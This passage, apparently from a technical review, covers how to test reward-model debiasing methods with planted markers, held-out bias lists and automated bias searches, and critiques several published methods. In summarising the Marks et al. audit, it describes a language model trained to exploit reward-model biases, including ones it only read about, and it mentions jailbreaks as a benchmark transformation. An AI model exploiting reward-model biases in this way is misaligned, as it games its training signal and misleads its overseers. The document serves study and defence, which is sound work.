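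Researchers should also train a control model on the same pairs, but with no link between the marker and which response wins. A reward model built on a language model may give lower scores to responses containing a nonsense word even without the plant, so the natural strength of "velmora" could be −0.4 instead of zero. Subtracting the control model's strength from the planted model's isolates the effect of the plant.

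Repeating the experiment at several insertion rates gives a dose-response curve. If the marker appears in a share p of preferred answers and 1 − p of rejected ones, the marker alone predicts a share p of preferences, and its weight is 2 ln(p / (1 − p)):

| Preferred / rejected answers with the marker | Accuracy from the marker alone | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% / 40% | 60% | 0.81 |
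| 70% / 30% | 70% | 1.69 |
| 80% / 20% | 80% | 2.77 |
| 90% / 10% | 90% | 4.39 |

The tester plots the measured strength against these weights, with and without debiasing. With debiasing, the line is flat if the method makes the reward model ignore the marker, slopes more gently if it weakens the marker's effect by a third, and starts flat and then climbs if it works only on weak correlations. Testing at a single insertion rate can't distinguish these cases. At rates below 50%, the marker indicates a worse answer, which exposes methods that can only lower rewards.

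Bias strength measures how much the marker changes the score, but not how many rankings it changes. To measure this, the tester reverses the correlation in the test pairs by adding the marker only to the worse answers. A model that relied on the marker alone would get every pair wrong. As with natural biases, the tester also needs pairs with the marker only in the better answer, to catch a model that has learned to penalise it. If the model ignores the marker, its accuracy will be the same on both sets and on unmarked pairs.

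### What the published planted tests measured

At least three studies of reward model debiasing have planted the same phrase, "Yes, you are right." In the earliest, on causal rewards, Wang and colleagues cut the share of test prompts on which the phrase dominated the policy's answers from 93% to 20%. The share was 63% with a second version of their method, which compared answers with and without the phrase but did not separate chosen answers from rejected ones.

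Both versions had a label for the planted feature, because their training penalty requires the developer to name the trait. The result therefore shows only that the method can remove a named bias.

The phrase "Yes, you are right" also had some bearing on reply quality in these data. Every prompt ended with the user suggesting the correct answer, so the phrase was true in the preferred reply, which gave that answer. In a rejected reply, it contradicted the wrong answer that followed. A reward model could have had good reason to reward the phrase in preferred replies and penalize it in rejected ones, a problem that a nonsense word avoids.

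Wang and colleagues also planted correlations by filtering product and film reviews so that, for example, every positive restaurant review mentioned food. The policy then classified reviews as positive or negative, and they measured how much mentioning a topic shifted its answers towards positive, with zero as the ideal. Their better version cut this shift from 18.9 to 0.5 for mentions of price in restaurant reviews, and accuracy rose. For mentions of comedy in film reviews, it cut the shift from 20.1 to 8.0, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned comedy fell from 75.8% to 56.4%, close to chance.

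Ng and colleagues repeated both kinds of plant with their own method, CARD. It encodes each prompt and answer as two sets of hidden variables, forces one set to be independent of a label for the spurious trait, and trains the reward model on that set alone. They planted the phrase at a rate of 80%, then tested on data where the rate ran from 80% down to 10%. In a second experiment, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, and the test data weakened this link step by step until it had reversed. The lowest accuracy across each range of test data was:

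| Reward model | Planted phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Causal reward model | 54% | 34% |
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD held up best, although it beat random scores by only 14 and 11 points. The models were small networks built on BERT, a much older and weaker language model than those used in current reward models. CARD also received a label for the planted trait in both experiments.

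Ng and colleagues have a theorem for the case without labels. It requires preferences from several people, each of whom responds to all the genuine qualities of an answer, and the theorem fails if they all share a spurious preference. They did not test this version on text, but an experiment could do so by planting a preference for one marker in half the labellers' choices and a preference for a second marker in everyone's. If the theorem carries over to practice, the method should discard the first marker and keep the second.

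The third study, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, comes closest to a dose-response curve. Its method, DIR, trains a second network to predict from the reward model's activations which answer in a pair has the bias, and trains the reward model to make that prediction fail. The second network learns from a bias label on every pair, so the developers again told the method which feature was planted.

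They added the phrase to one answer in 20%, 40% or 80% of pairs. Within those pairs, it went to the preferred answer 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, which corresponds to weights of −0.85, 0 and 0.85. They compared DIR with an ordinary reward model and with InfoRM, a method that compresses the model's internal representation without any bias labels. The table shows the results with the phrase in 80% of pairs. The first figure in each cell is accuracy on the original test pairs, and the second is accuracy after adding the phrase to the worse answers:

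| Phrase in the preferred answer | Ordinary | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3 → 90.7 | 89.5 → 91.9 | 88.0 → 92.2 |
| 50% | 86.3 → 85.3 | 86.3 → 87.5 | 86.2 → 90.3 |
| 70% | 86.4 → 79.7 | 86.4 → 84.0 | 87.2 → 86.2 |

When the phrase was correlated with the preferred answer, adding it to worse answers lowered the ordinary model's result by 6.7 points, InfoRM's by 2.4 and DIR's by 1.0. InfoRM's result is the best evidence in these studies of protection against a planted feature that nobody had specified. But DIR gained 4.1 points in the middle row, where the phrase carried no information, so shifts of that size can happen without any planted correlation. The 1.4-point difference between DIR and InfoRM is therefore too small to mean much.

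The top row shows why a test also needs better answers that contain the phrase. All three models gained accuracy because they had learned that the phrase was a bad sign, and DIR's gain of 4.2 points suggests that it still used the phrase.

Another experiment came close to testing a held-out planted feature. The developers trained a version of DIR with labels for length but not for the phrase, on data that contained the phrase. They report its scores on a general benchmark but not on the phrase test, so it is unknown whether protection against length bias carries over to the phrase. The version with both labels resisted the phrase less well than the version with only the phrase label. With the phrase in 40% of pairs, accuracy on the altered pairs was 84.4% with both labels and 88.6% with only the phrase label.

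### A list of invented biases

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic) uses a much longer list of invented biases, although it studies a policy instead of a reward model. The list contains 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

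They first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents, such as news stories and paper abstracts, that described all 52 biases as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, using a simulated reward model that had those 47 biases and did not reward or penalize the other five. They also removed demonstrations in which any of the five could have applied.

Marks and colleagues measured how often the model exploited each bias in answers where it could apply, such as recipes for the chocolate bias. The rate rose for the five held-out biases as well as for the other 47, and two other ways of splitting the list gave similar results. When they skipped the documents, the model exploited the held-out biases much less. It had learned to do whatever it believed reward models liked, and it learned what they liked from the documents.

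A tester could copy the design for debiasing by inventing a long list of biases, giving the debiasing method most of them, testing on the rest, and repeating with other splits. However, the model had read about the five biases that were held out of the reward, and in a debiasing test this would leak information about the held-out biases. The experiment without documents suggests how large the leak can be, since a model that has read about a bias may act on it without any training examples. This supports the worry that a language model writing counterfactual pairs will use what it has read about length bias.

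### Are planted features too easy?

A planted word is a crude bias that always looks the same and appears in the same place, so a network may learn it faster than a natural bias and lose it more easily. A method such as LFF, which targets whatever a network learns first, would be well suited to finding it.

The DIR study gives some evidence that planted biases are easier to remove than natural ones. The study added pairs, about 2% of the data, in which a bold or list-formatted answer wrongly beat the same answer in plain text. An ordinary reward model then preferred the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. DIR brought these figures down to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal 50%. On natural length bias, the same method lowered the correlation between score and length only from 0.53 to 0.47. The contrast is large, although the two measures differ and some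 of the remaining correlation may be legitimate because longer answers are sometimes better.

Planted features enter a reward model only through the preference data, but natural biases may also come from the language model it was built on. In the data for the length experiment, the preferred answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, counting the prompt), yet the ordinary model's scores rose with length. This bias toward length may have come from the underlying language model, or from a pattern that the averages hide. A method could therefore learn to ignore planted features without reducing biases that the reward model inherited before it saw any preferences.

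For these reasons, success on a withheld planted feature is weak evidence that a method protects against natural biases. Failure is more informative, because if a method can't stop a reward model from rewarding a nonsense word unless someone names the word, there is little reason to expect it to handle a subtle trait that nobody has noticed. Failure is less informative when the planted feature is so strong that no method could remove it, which is another reason to try several insertion rates.

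The tester can estimate how easy the plants are to remove by also running the method with each bias named. If it removes 95% of a named plant but 60% of a named natural bias, the plant is the easier target. The tester should then expect a 40% reduction in an unnamed plant to correspond to a smaller reduction in an unnamed natural bias. Matching plants and natural biases on normalised strength in the untreated model also helps.

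### From single words to meanings

Harder plants make the test more realistic, though they give up some of its precision:

| Kind of plant | Example | What the reward model has to pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | "Velmora" at the end | One fixed string |
| Pattern | Exactly four items in every list | A form that can hold any content |
| Meaning | An example set on a farm | An idea with many possible wordings |
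| Meaning on some prompts | A farm example, only in answers about money | A combination of prompt and answer |

A program can insert a single word, but a language model has to write the farm examples, and it may change other parts of the answer too. If only the marked answers pass through the model, its style becomes a second planted feature. The tester should therefore also have the model rewrite the unmarked answers without adding a farm. They should also check that the farm example doesn't make the answer better or worse, because a feature that carries meaning may affect quality.

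Traits that apply only to some prompts are easy to miss. Suppose questions about money make up 2% of prompts, and the tester plants the farm example in 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected answers to them. Among those pairs, the weight is still 2.77. Over the whole dataset, the farm example alone predicts 50.6% of preferences, and the average bias strength is about 0.06 if it has no effect elsewhere. A broad audit would probably report no bias. The tester has to measure bias strength on the prompts where the trait can apply, as Marks and colleagues did.

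### Running a sealed list

A planted feature is hard to keep secret from a developer who needs the preference data. A word that appears in 80% of winning answers and 20% of losing ones will stand out in any comparison of word counts. Marks and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked four teams to work out what was wrong with their model. Three of the teams could search a collection in which one in 10,000 documents was invented, and all three found the invented documents, the fastest in 90 minutes. The fourth team had no access to the data and did not find them.

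The third party that holds the test families should therefore keep the planted data too:

1. It draws up the list, covering all four kinds of plant, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Anyone can later use this short code to check that the list hasn't changed.
2. It assigns each trait an insertion rate at random. Some traits get rates below 50%, and a few get exactly 50% and act as controls.
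3. It trains untreated reward models and replaces any plant that they failed to learn, before running any debiasing method.
4. It runs the developer's finished code, with and without the plants named, and publishes the results for every trait together with the list.

It isn't cheating for a method to find "velmora" by scanning the data automatically, since such methods are meant to find unnamed biases. It would be cheating for a person to adjust the method after looking at the data.

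The third party shouldn't use a language model to invent the traits, because another model might produce the same ones. Marks and colleagues noticed that their models kept reusing a few invented names. One team found the documents partly by searching for "Carlos Mendoza", a name that the training data had used for an unrelated fictional person. Drawing words and topics at random from a large dictionary avoids this.

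Planting the whole list in one dataset would save compute, but the effects of the markers would add up. Twelve independent markers, each in 60% of preferred answers and 40% of rejected ones, would together predict about 84% of preferences, more than a single marker at 80% and 20%, and could outweigh the content of the answers. Two or three markers per dataset are safer. Researchers can also use the same lists to measure how many biases an automated search finds.

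Each list of traits can serve as a held-out test only once, because anyone can look up the traits after the list is published. This is already true of "Yes, you are right", so a developer who tests against that phrase in 2026 is testing against a known bias.

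## Can automated searches supply biases the method has not seen?

Planted features are new but artificial. Reward models also have many natural biases, and an automated search can look for them without starting from a list. If a search finds a bias after a debiasing method is finished, the developer can't have tuned the method against it. Such a bias is about as close as a tester can get to a natural one that nobody has named. Search tools exist, but none of the studies described here used one to test a finished debiasing method. The searches also miss some biases, which can make a method look better than it is.

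### Proposing traits and testing them

The search that found the triple spaces in Skywork-V2-8B needs only the reward model's scores and no access to its weights. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy wrote short descriptions of 20 prompt topics, such as Python bugs or requests to affirm a conspiracy theory, and had language models expand each into a set of prompts. For each topic, the search works like this:

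1. Six open language models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several scored answers to one prompt and proposes traits that are more common in the high-scoring ones.
3. A rewriter adds each trait to existing answers. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges which is better.
4. The search keeps about 16 traits that combine a high bias strength with a low rate of approval from the judge.
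5. A language model writes four variations on each survivor, and the search returns to step 3.

The prompt in step 2 doesn't mention reward models, because a language model told the purpose might repeat biases described in its training data. The prompt also reverses the scores, so that the model looks for faults in high-scoring answers that appear to have scored badly. Each full run tests 320 traits, 64 at the start and 64 in each of four later rounds.

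The triple spaces show why step 4 weighs two measures together. The search proposed "minor spelling or typographical errors" because one sampled answer contained a typo. Adding typos lowered the reward model's score by 0.40, so this was not a bias, but the trait survived because the judge picked the version with typos in only 6% of pairs. Its first variation, repeated words, lowered the score by 0.76. The next, extra spacing, raised it by 0.91 and led to triple spaces. A search that kept only rewarded traits would have dropped typos in the first round, before it tried extra spacing.

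### What the search found

Wang and colleagues measured the surviving traits again on held-out prompts, then removed duplicates and anything that people would not mind. This left 17 traits from seven of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, they counted an effect only if it was significant at the 1% level with at least two of three rewriters. The reward model significantly favoured 13 of the 17 traits, the judge significantly rejected 12, and ten passed both tests. Averaged over the three rewriters, the results for those ten were:

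| Trait | Topic of the prompts | Bias strength | Judge picks the version with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | Conspiracy theories | 2.82 | 21% |
| Explains technical terms in brackets | The model's consciousness | 1.72 | 34% |
| Adds a checklist for reporting the behaviour | Help with unethical behaviour | 1.47 | 20% |
| Opens by claiming to be objective | Political opinions | 1.27 | 39% |
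| Quotes a named official without a source | Made-up events | 1.21 | 13% |
| Encourages the user to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | 1.21 | 33% |
| Describes mistakes that get people caught | Help with unethical behaviour | 1.19 | 34% |
| Puts triple spaces between words | Political opinions | 1.16 | 2% |
| Claims to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | 0.79 | 12% |
| Calls vigilance responsible scepticism | Conspiracy theories | 0.56 | 22% |

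Few developers would have put these on a list of biases. Some are less clear cases than others, since some readers would see no harm in the first, a sentence about seeking support, but nobody would defend rewarding triple spaces. The trait about getting caught is worrying because the rewriter often attached it to a refusal. For example, the reward model gave a higher score to an answer that declined to help someone sneak into a concert and then listed what gives people away.

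A search may also describe a bias too narrowly. After the search found the bias for unsourced quotations, Wang and colleagues wrote a broader trait by hand: subtly false details about a made-up event. This is the invented-detail bias listed earlier. It was about twice as strong as the quotation bias, and the judge picked the version with false details in only 16% of pairs. A tester who measured only the trait as the search worded it would have underestimated the bias.

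Triple spaces raised the score on 13 of the 20 topics and lowered it on the other seven, so a report of a discovered bias should include the prompts on which the search found it.

### Iteration and recall

To see whether the repeated rounds helped, Wang and colleagues compared five rounds with three rounds and with a single round, testing 320 traits each time. They scored each run by adding up the strengths of the biases it found, with a discount for near-duplicates:

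score = Σ Rᵢ × (1 − highest similarity to any stronger bias)

Rᵢ is the strength of bias i, and a text-embedding model measures the similarity between the biases' descriptions. A run that found two biases with strengths of 2.0 and 1.5 would score 3.5 if they were unrelated, but 2.15 if their similarity was 0.9. Five rounds did best, followed by three and then one. The researchers ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any biases to compare, so they describe the result as qualitative.

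Their test of recall, the share of real biases that a search finds, covers only the proposal in step 2. They planted a bias directly in the scores, without retraining. The same model served as both the reward model and the judge. Answers containing the trait got a bonus in the reward model's scores and an equal penalty in the judge's. They added random noise to both sets of scores. The three traits were an opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists.

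The language model often proposed the right trait even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. Wang and colleagues point out that this suggests the model wasn't strictly looking for what separates high scores from low ones. It may have just been listing obvious features of the answers. A made-up word would be a harder test, because a model listing obvious features would be unlikely to mention it unless the scores pointed to it.

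The success rate was also highest when many of the sampled answers had the trait and many did not. Step 2 can't propose a trait that appears in no sample. Triple spaces appeared in none of the sampled answers, so they came from the variations, and nobody has measured the variations' recall. Each success rate in the test comes from ten attempts, so a rate of 80% has a 95% interval of about 49% to 94%.

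### Other places to search

A search can also look for cues in preference pairs without using a reward model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have GPT-4o read training examples without their labels and write each suspected pattern as a one-line program that returns true or false. They run the programs on the data and keep the patterns that are linked to a label in one part of the data and again in another. They measure this link with the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

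They ran this search on the six parts of RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference pairs. In the part that tests focus, it found length and formatting cues, mostly in the rejected answers. In the part that tests factual accuracy, it found Markdown headings. Length also predicted the label among pairs meant to be ties, with an odds ratio of 2.0. In the safety part, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, though refusing an unsafe request may be the better answer.

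These are cues in a dataset, and a reward model might not use them. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns and edited each one out to see whether text classifiers' predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the patterns, and RoBERTa, which has stronger pretraining, relied on six. The pattern that neither model used had an odds ratio of 10. Before using the RewardBench 2 cues as test biases, a tester would have to check with counterfactual pairs how much a particular reward model relies on each one. The search would also miss any bias that the reward model inherited from its underlying language model and that leaves no trace in the dataset.

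One way to search for biases is to examine the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks them into a large number of features, many of which match a recognisable idea. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) trained six sparse autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on a preference model with seven billion parameters. They then switched off the most influential features to see how the score changed. Features for web addresses lowered the score, and features for "Thank you. No problem!" and "You're right" raised it. Adding the thanks to a correct answer about the capital of France improved its score.

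A search with sparse autoencoders doesn't need a judge or a rewriter to detect a trait, so it could find biases that the other searches miss. But switching off the features usually accounted for only part of the score difference. Riggs and Brinkmann looked at only the 2,000 pairs with the widest score gaps, out of about 155,000. They had not tested whether just reading high-scoring answers would have worked as well, a question a reader raised in the discussion under the post. Wang and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders on reward models and found them less useful than their own search.

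OpenAI's Argo, described in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), trains a language model to write a marking guide and rewards it when a judge using the guide makes the same choices as the reward model. One guide showed that a reward model trained on the preferences of ordinary users favoured concrete output even when it had minor inaccuracies, and tended to favour responses that accepted the user's premise. The guides matched that reward model's choices on about 76% of held-out pairs, leaving roughly a quarter unexplained. Argo is a good source of candidate biases, but a tester would still have to check each one with counterfactual pairs. A single guide for a whole domain is also unlikely to mention anything as specific as triple spaces.

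*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to Wang and colleagues' search. It trains a language model to read two scored answers and list behaviours that might explain the gap. A rewriter then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. Passing explanations become the training signal for the explainer.

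On the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, the best trained explainers passed both checks about 45% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4o without this training. The checks test only the direction of each change, so the pass rate would be 25% if both directions were coin flips.

He and colleagues then applied the explainer to 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept an explanation only if it passed both checks and the reward model's ranking of that pair differed from the human choice. GPT-5.5 merged the remaining explanations into six mechanisms: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context back, widening the scope, sounding decisive, and quoting precise uncertainty.

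### When a discovered bias is a fair test

A discovered bias counts as unseen only if the debiasing method was frozen before the search started, including its weights, its settings, the prompts used to generate its training pairs, and the rule for picking a checkpoint. If the developer changes any of these after seeing the discovered biases, the test becomes another case of selection leakage.

The tester should **search the debiased model as well as the original**, with the same budget. Searching only the original favours the method, because the strongest traits found there owe part of their measured strength to luck. If a trait with a true strength of 0.6 measures 1.0 during the search, a debiasing method that did nothing would appear to cut it by 40% when the tester measured it again. This is a practical concern, since four of Wang and colleagues' 17 traits passed validation but had no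 significant effect on the reward model in the final test. The tester should measure every trait found again in both models, on prompts that the search never used.

Searching the original reward model also can't reveal biases that debiasing created or uncovered. Suppose a method shrinks ten biases found in the original model by 60%, but a search of the debiased model finds ten new ones as strong as the first ten were before debiasing. The first result alone would look like broad protection, even though the method had mostly replaced one set of biases with another.

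The search tool should share no model or prompts with the method. If the same language model writes the method's training pairs and proposes traits for the search, the search will tend to suggest traits the method already covers, and both will miss the same ones. Sharing a judge is worse, because the method may have been trained to agree with it. If the developer used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label training pairs, debiasing would push the reward model towards Claude's preferences. A search that defines a bias as a disagreement with Claude would then find few biases, even if people disagreed with the reward model's scores.

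Finally, a tester can **use each discovered bias only once**. It becomes a named bias once a developer trains against it or adjusts a setting because of it. Publishing it has much the same effect, as it does for a list of planted traits, and the triple spaces have been public since February 2026. A discovered bias that closely resembles a named one belongs to the same family, so it can't stand in for an unseen one.

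### What RewardExplainer's loop tested

He and colleagues went on to train reward models against the mechanisms they had found, which makes their study a useful example of finds turning into named biases. For each mechanism, they took 500 preference pairs and had GPT-4o add the behaviour to the rejected answer. After filtering, they had between 528 and 811 targeted pairs for each of three reward models, which they mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs. For comparison, they trained a second version of each reward model on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary. The accuracies, in percent, were:

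| Reward model | RewardHackBench: before | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs | JudgeBiasBench: before | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The comparison with ordinary pairs shows how much of the gain did not come from the mechanisms. On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone account for 6.0 points of RM-Mistral's 8.5-point gain. The mechanisms added more on JudgeBiasBench, 4.4 points for RM-Mistral and 5.3 for FsfairX. They added almost nothing for Skywork.

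Neither benchmark supplied training pairs, so the test examples were separate from the training data, but the traits overlapped. JudgeBiasBench tests length and confidence, which are close to two traits in the training data, padding and sounding decisive. He and colleagues had also trained the explainer partly on two collections of reward-hacking examples to widen its coverage of reward hacking. Mengnan Du, a member of the team, also co-wrote the paper they cite for RewardHackBench, so the team probably knew which kinds of exploit it contained.

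One RewardHackBench category, broken reasoning, doesn't resemble any of the six mechanisms found in RM-Mistral. The targeted version scored 84.3% on it and the ordinary one 79.3%. This is the best hint of transfer in the study, but judging from the percentages, the category probably has about 140 pairs, so the difference would be seven pairs. The targeted version did slightly worse than the ordinary one on the style category, which sounds closest to polished language.

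The training pairs could also have taught the opposite bias, as in Zhou and colleagues' study, because He and colleagues put each behaviour only in the rejected answer and discarded any pair whose preferred answer also had it. They don't report testing pairs where the better answer has the behaviour, or running the explainer again on the debiased models to see whether new mechanisms had replaced the old ones.

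### What a search can miss

The search misses any bias the judge shares with the reward model, because it keeps only traits on which the two disagree. It can also miss a bias when the judge has no preference. On Python questions, ending an answer with "Hope this helps!" raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by about 0.9 points with all three rewriters. The judge picked each version exactly half the time, so the phrase failed the test for a bias, even though it raises the score without improving the answer. To catch such cases, testers should also list traits with high bias strength and a neutral judge verdict, and have people review them.

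He and colleagues use human choices instead of a judge, which has the same weakness because people also favour long or confident answers. Their filter keeps a mechanism only if it appears where the reward model and the human disagree, so it will rarely keep a bias that both share. In a separate analysis of 100 pairs, the explainer found that RM-Mistral preferred friendly, validating language, which He and colleagues link to flattery. That preference is not among the six mechanisms.

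The rewriter can also mislead a search by changing more than the mechanism being tested. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the question is "Why can cattle fly?" and the mechanism is answering directly before giving context. The original answer said, confusingly, that cattle have wings or the ability to fly but can't do so naturally. The rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The new opening is more direct, but it also gives the correct answer, which the original had muddled.

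The choice of rewriter can affect which biases a search finds. To save money, Wang and colleagues used only GPT-5 mini during the search and added the other two rewriters at validation. In the final test, GPT-5 mini produced the largest effect for 12 of the 17 traits, when about six would be expected if the three were interchangeable. For long bullet points in TikTok ideas, its rewrites gained 6.4 points, while those of the other two gained 0.3 and 1.0. The search had probably favoured traits for which GPT-5 mini made other changes that raised the score. If those changes made answers longer, a method trained against length would shrink the discovered "bias" and appear to protect against a new one. Comparing the length and layout of the two versions in each pair would catch the most likely cases.

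An empty result is the hardest to interpret. UNMASK tested 95 candidate patterns on RewardBench 2's precise instruction-following section, and none survived. Ravuru and Srivastava can't tell whether there was nothing to find or whether their programs couldn't express it. A one-line program can count list items but can't recognise flattery. Wang and colleagues' search found nothing on 13 of 20 topics, and they doubt that it was exhaustive.

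A search may find fewer biases in a debiased model than in the original because the method removed some or because it made the remaining ones harder to find. A tester can check by adding a known bonus to both models' scores for a dozen made-up traits, as Wang and colleagues did with three familiar ones, and running the whole search on each model. If the search recovers nine of the twelve in the original and eight in the debiased model, a fall from ten naturally occurring biases to three is probably real. If it recovers nine in the original but only two in the debiased model, the same fall is very weak evidence that the method removed biases.

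## What do current debiasing papers actually test?

A developer who has removed a reward model's length bias could make three further claims. Extension is the claim that the same method will remove the bias toward bold type once someone supplies examples of it. Transfer is the claim that the length correction also works on new prompts or in another reward model. Protection against an unnamed bias is the claim that the bias toward bold type has already shrunk, although nobody mentioned it. Only a test on a withheld bias supports this last claim.

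Papers often blur these claims by calling their benchmarks out-of-distribution. Srivastava and colleagues use the term for RewardBench and reWordBench, and *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) uses it for RewardBench and RM-Bench. These benchmarks contain prompts from outside the training data, but the biases in them can still be familiar ones, such as length, so a good score may show transfer without showing protection.

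The table compares CROME, from Srivastava and colleagues; PRISM, from Ye and colleagues; and CIRM, the neuron-editing method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*.

| | CROME | PRISM | CIRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the developers tell the method? | No list of biases; a language model lists five qualities for each prompt | Length, variety of vocabulary, flattery, creativity, helpfulness | Five common spurious features |
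| How did they choose its settings? | Compared versions on RewardBench and reWordBench; separate selection data not stated | Fixed schedule for the penalties; reason for the schedule not stated | Tried 100 combinations on 500 benchmark examples |
| Did they withhold a test bias from both? | No | No | No |
| Did they optimise a policy against the result? | Yes, by best-of-N selection and by training | Yes, by best-of-8 selection and by training | Yes, by training |

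CROME comes closest to holding out a bias, because its training pairs contain none of reWordBench's transformations. But its developers also compared versions of the method on reWordBench. The policy results cover win rates, answer length, safety and mathematics, and none measures a bias that was new to the method.

### How CROME makes its training pairs

CROME adds two kinds of synthetic pair to ordinary preference data. One kind teaches the reward model what quality looks like, and the other teaches it to ignore everything else:

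1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers, then lists five qualities that matter for that prompt.
2. It rewrites the rejected answer to improve one quality at a time, and the preferred answer to degrade one quality at a time. A further prompt checks that only the intended quality changed.
3. CROME takes two answers to the same question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie.
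4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and CROME discards those it already handles well.

In one example, the user asks for a table of two causes of global warming. The version with degraded accuracy claims that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter", and the reward model learns to rank it below the original.

One of the ties uses two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy, and attaches them to a question about two kinds of computer cable. Neither answer is any use, so the reward model should score them equally. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

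−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart.

The argument that the method protects against unnamed biases rests mainly on the ties. When Gemini makes an answer clearer, it may also make it longer, so the pair teaches the reward model to reward length as well as clarity. Putting the same two answers under an unrelated question and labeling them a tie teaches it that extra length has no value by itself. The same applies to any other trait that changed along with the clarity, even if nobody noticed the change.

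The filter in step 4 adds to this by keeping a tie only if the ordinary reward model gives one of the two answers more than a 70% chance of winning. The training data therefore concentrate on cases where something irrelevant sways that model. CROME generates about 20 new pairs for every original one and ends up with a dataset about 3.5 times the original size.

There are two gaps in the argument. A trait that appears in no training answer can't appear in a tie, so CROME would probably have no pairs that teach it to ignore triple spaces. The ties also show the reward model only irrelevant answers. Take a reward model whose score is

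relevance × (quality + bonus for bullet points)

where relevance is 0 or 1. It would score every tie correctly and still reward bullet points in every relevant answer.

CROME's lists of qualities can also include familiar biases. For the global warming prompt, the qualities are accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Gemini degraded conciseness by padding the answer with repetition, and that pair trains the reward model to give padded answers lower scores. Format is a fair quality here, since the user asked for a table, but the padded pair shows that a method without a list of biases can still train the reward model directly against one.

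On 1,105 RewardBench pairs in which the better answer was at least 20 tokens shorter, CROME was right 83.1% of the time, compared with 65.3% for an ordinary model. That is a large gain, but it is closer to the removal of a named bias, length, than to protection against an unknown one. There is no matching result for pairs in which the better answer was longer, so CROME may have reversed the bias and come to favor shorter answers.

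### CROME's accuracy

Srivastava and colleagues trained two types of model. The pairwise type reads two answers together and picks one, while the scoring type gives each answer its own number and is a reward model in the usual sense. They compared CROME with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds training pairs built from answers to other questions. These are the accuracies, in percent, for models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT:

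| Method | Pairwise: RewardBench | Pairwise: reWordBench | Scoring: RewardBench | Scoring: reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.2 | 60.0 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 64.7 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| CROME | 87.8 | 72.7 | 85.5 | 69.8 |

CROME's headline gain of 5.3 points over RRM on RewardBench is for pairwise reward models. For scoring reward models, the gain is 2.0 points, and CROME trails RRM by 3.3 points on difficult chat questions.

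Neither more data nor a good teacher fully explains CROME's gains. RRM with 50% more preference data still scored 82.6% on RewardBench. Gemini scored 85.0% when judging the pairs directly, below the pairwise model trained on its rewrites. The choice of teacher does matter, though, as CROME's reWordBench accuracy was 67.9% when the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT wrote the pairs, about five points lower than with Gemini.

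CROME averaged 63.6% on the newer RewardBench 2, compared with 62.0% for RRM. CROME was better on factual accuracy, safety and ties, but worse on mathematics, focus and precise instruction-following.

reWordBench offers the better evidence on unnamed biases. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description because the original data were not public. Their breakdown by transformation, for the pairwise model, gives an average gain over RRM of 9.1 points, with improvements on 21 of 23 transformations.

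Much of that average comes from jailbreaks, which are instructions added to a prompt to trick a model into accepting harmful answers. CROME gained between 28 and 51 points on three of the four jailbreak transformations, and an average of 4.2 points over the other 19 transformations. Resisting jailbreaks is valuable, but a jailbreak is a change to the prompt, so it isn't a bias in the sense of a trait of the answer.

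The most convincing result comes from RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where a box marks the better answer. When the two answers swapped formats, CROME beat RRM by 24.5 points in one combination of base model and model type, and by at least 13 points in every other. CROME was not given the boxes as a bias to remove, so this is evidence that it can weaken a bias nobody has specified. However, its developers may well have known about the boxes, since they were rebuilding the benchmark that exposed the problem.

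CROME's protection was uneven. When the losing program was appended to the winning one and vice versa, the pairwise version of CROME did 31.1 points worse than RRM, while the scoring version was about level with RRM.

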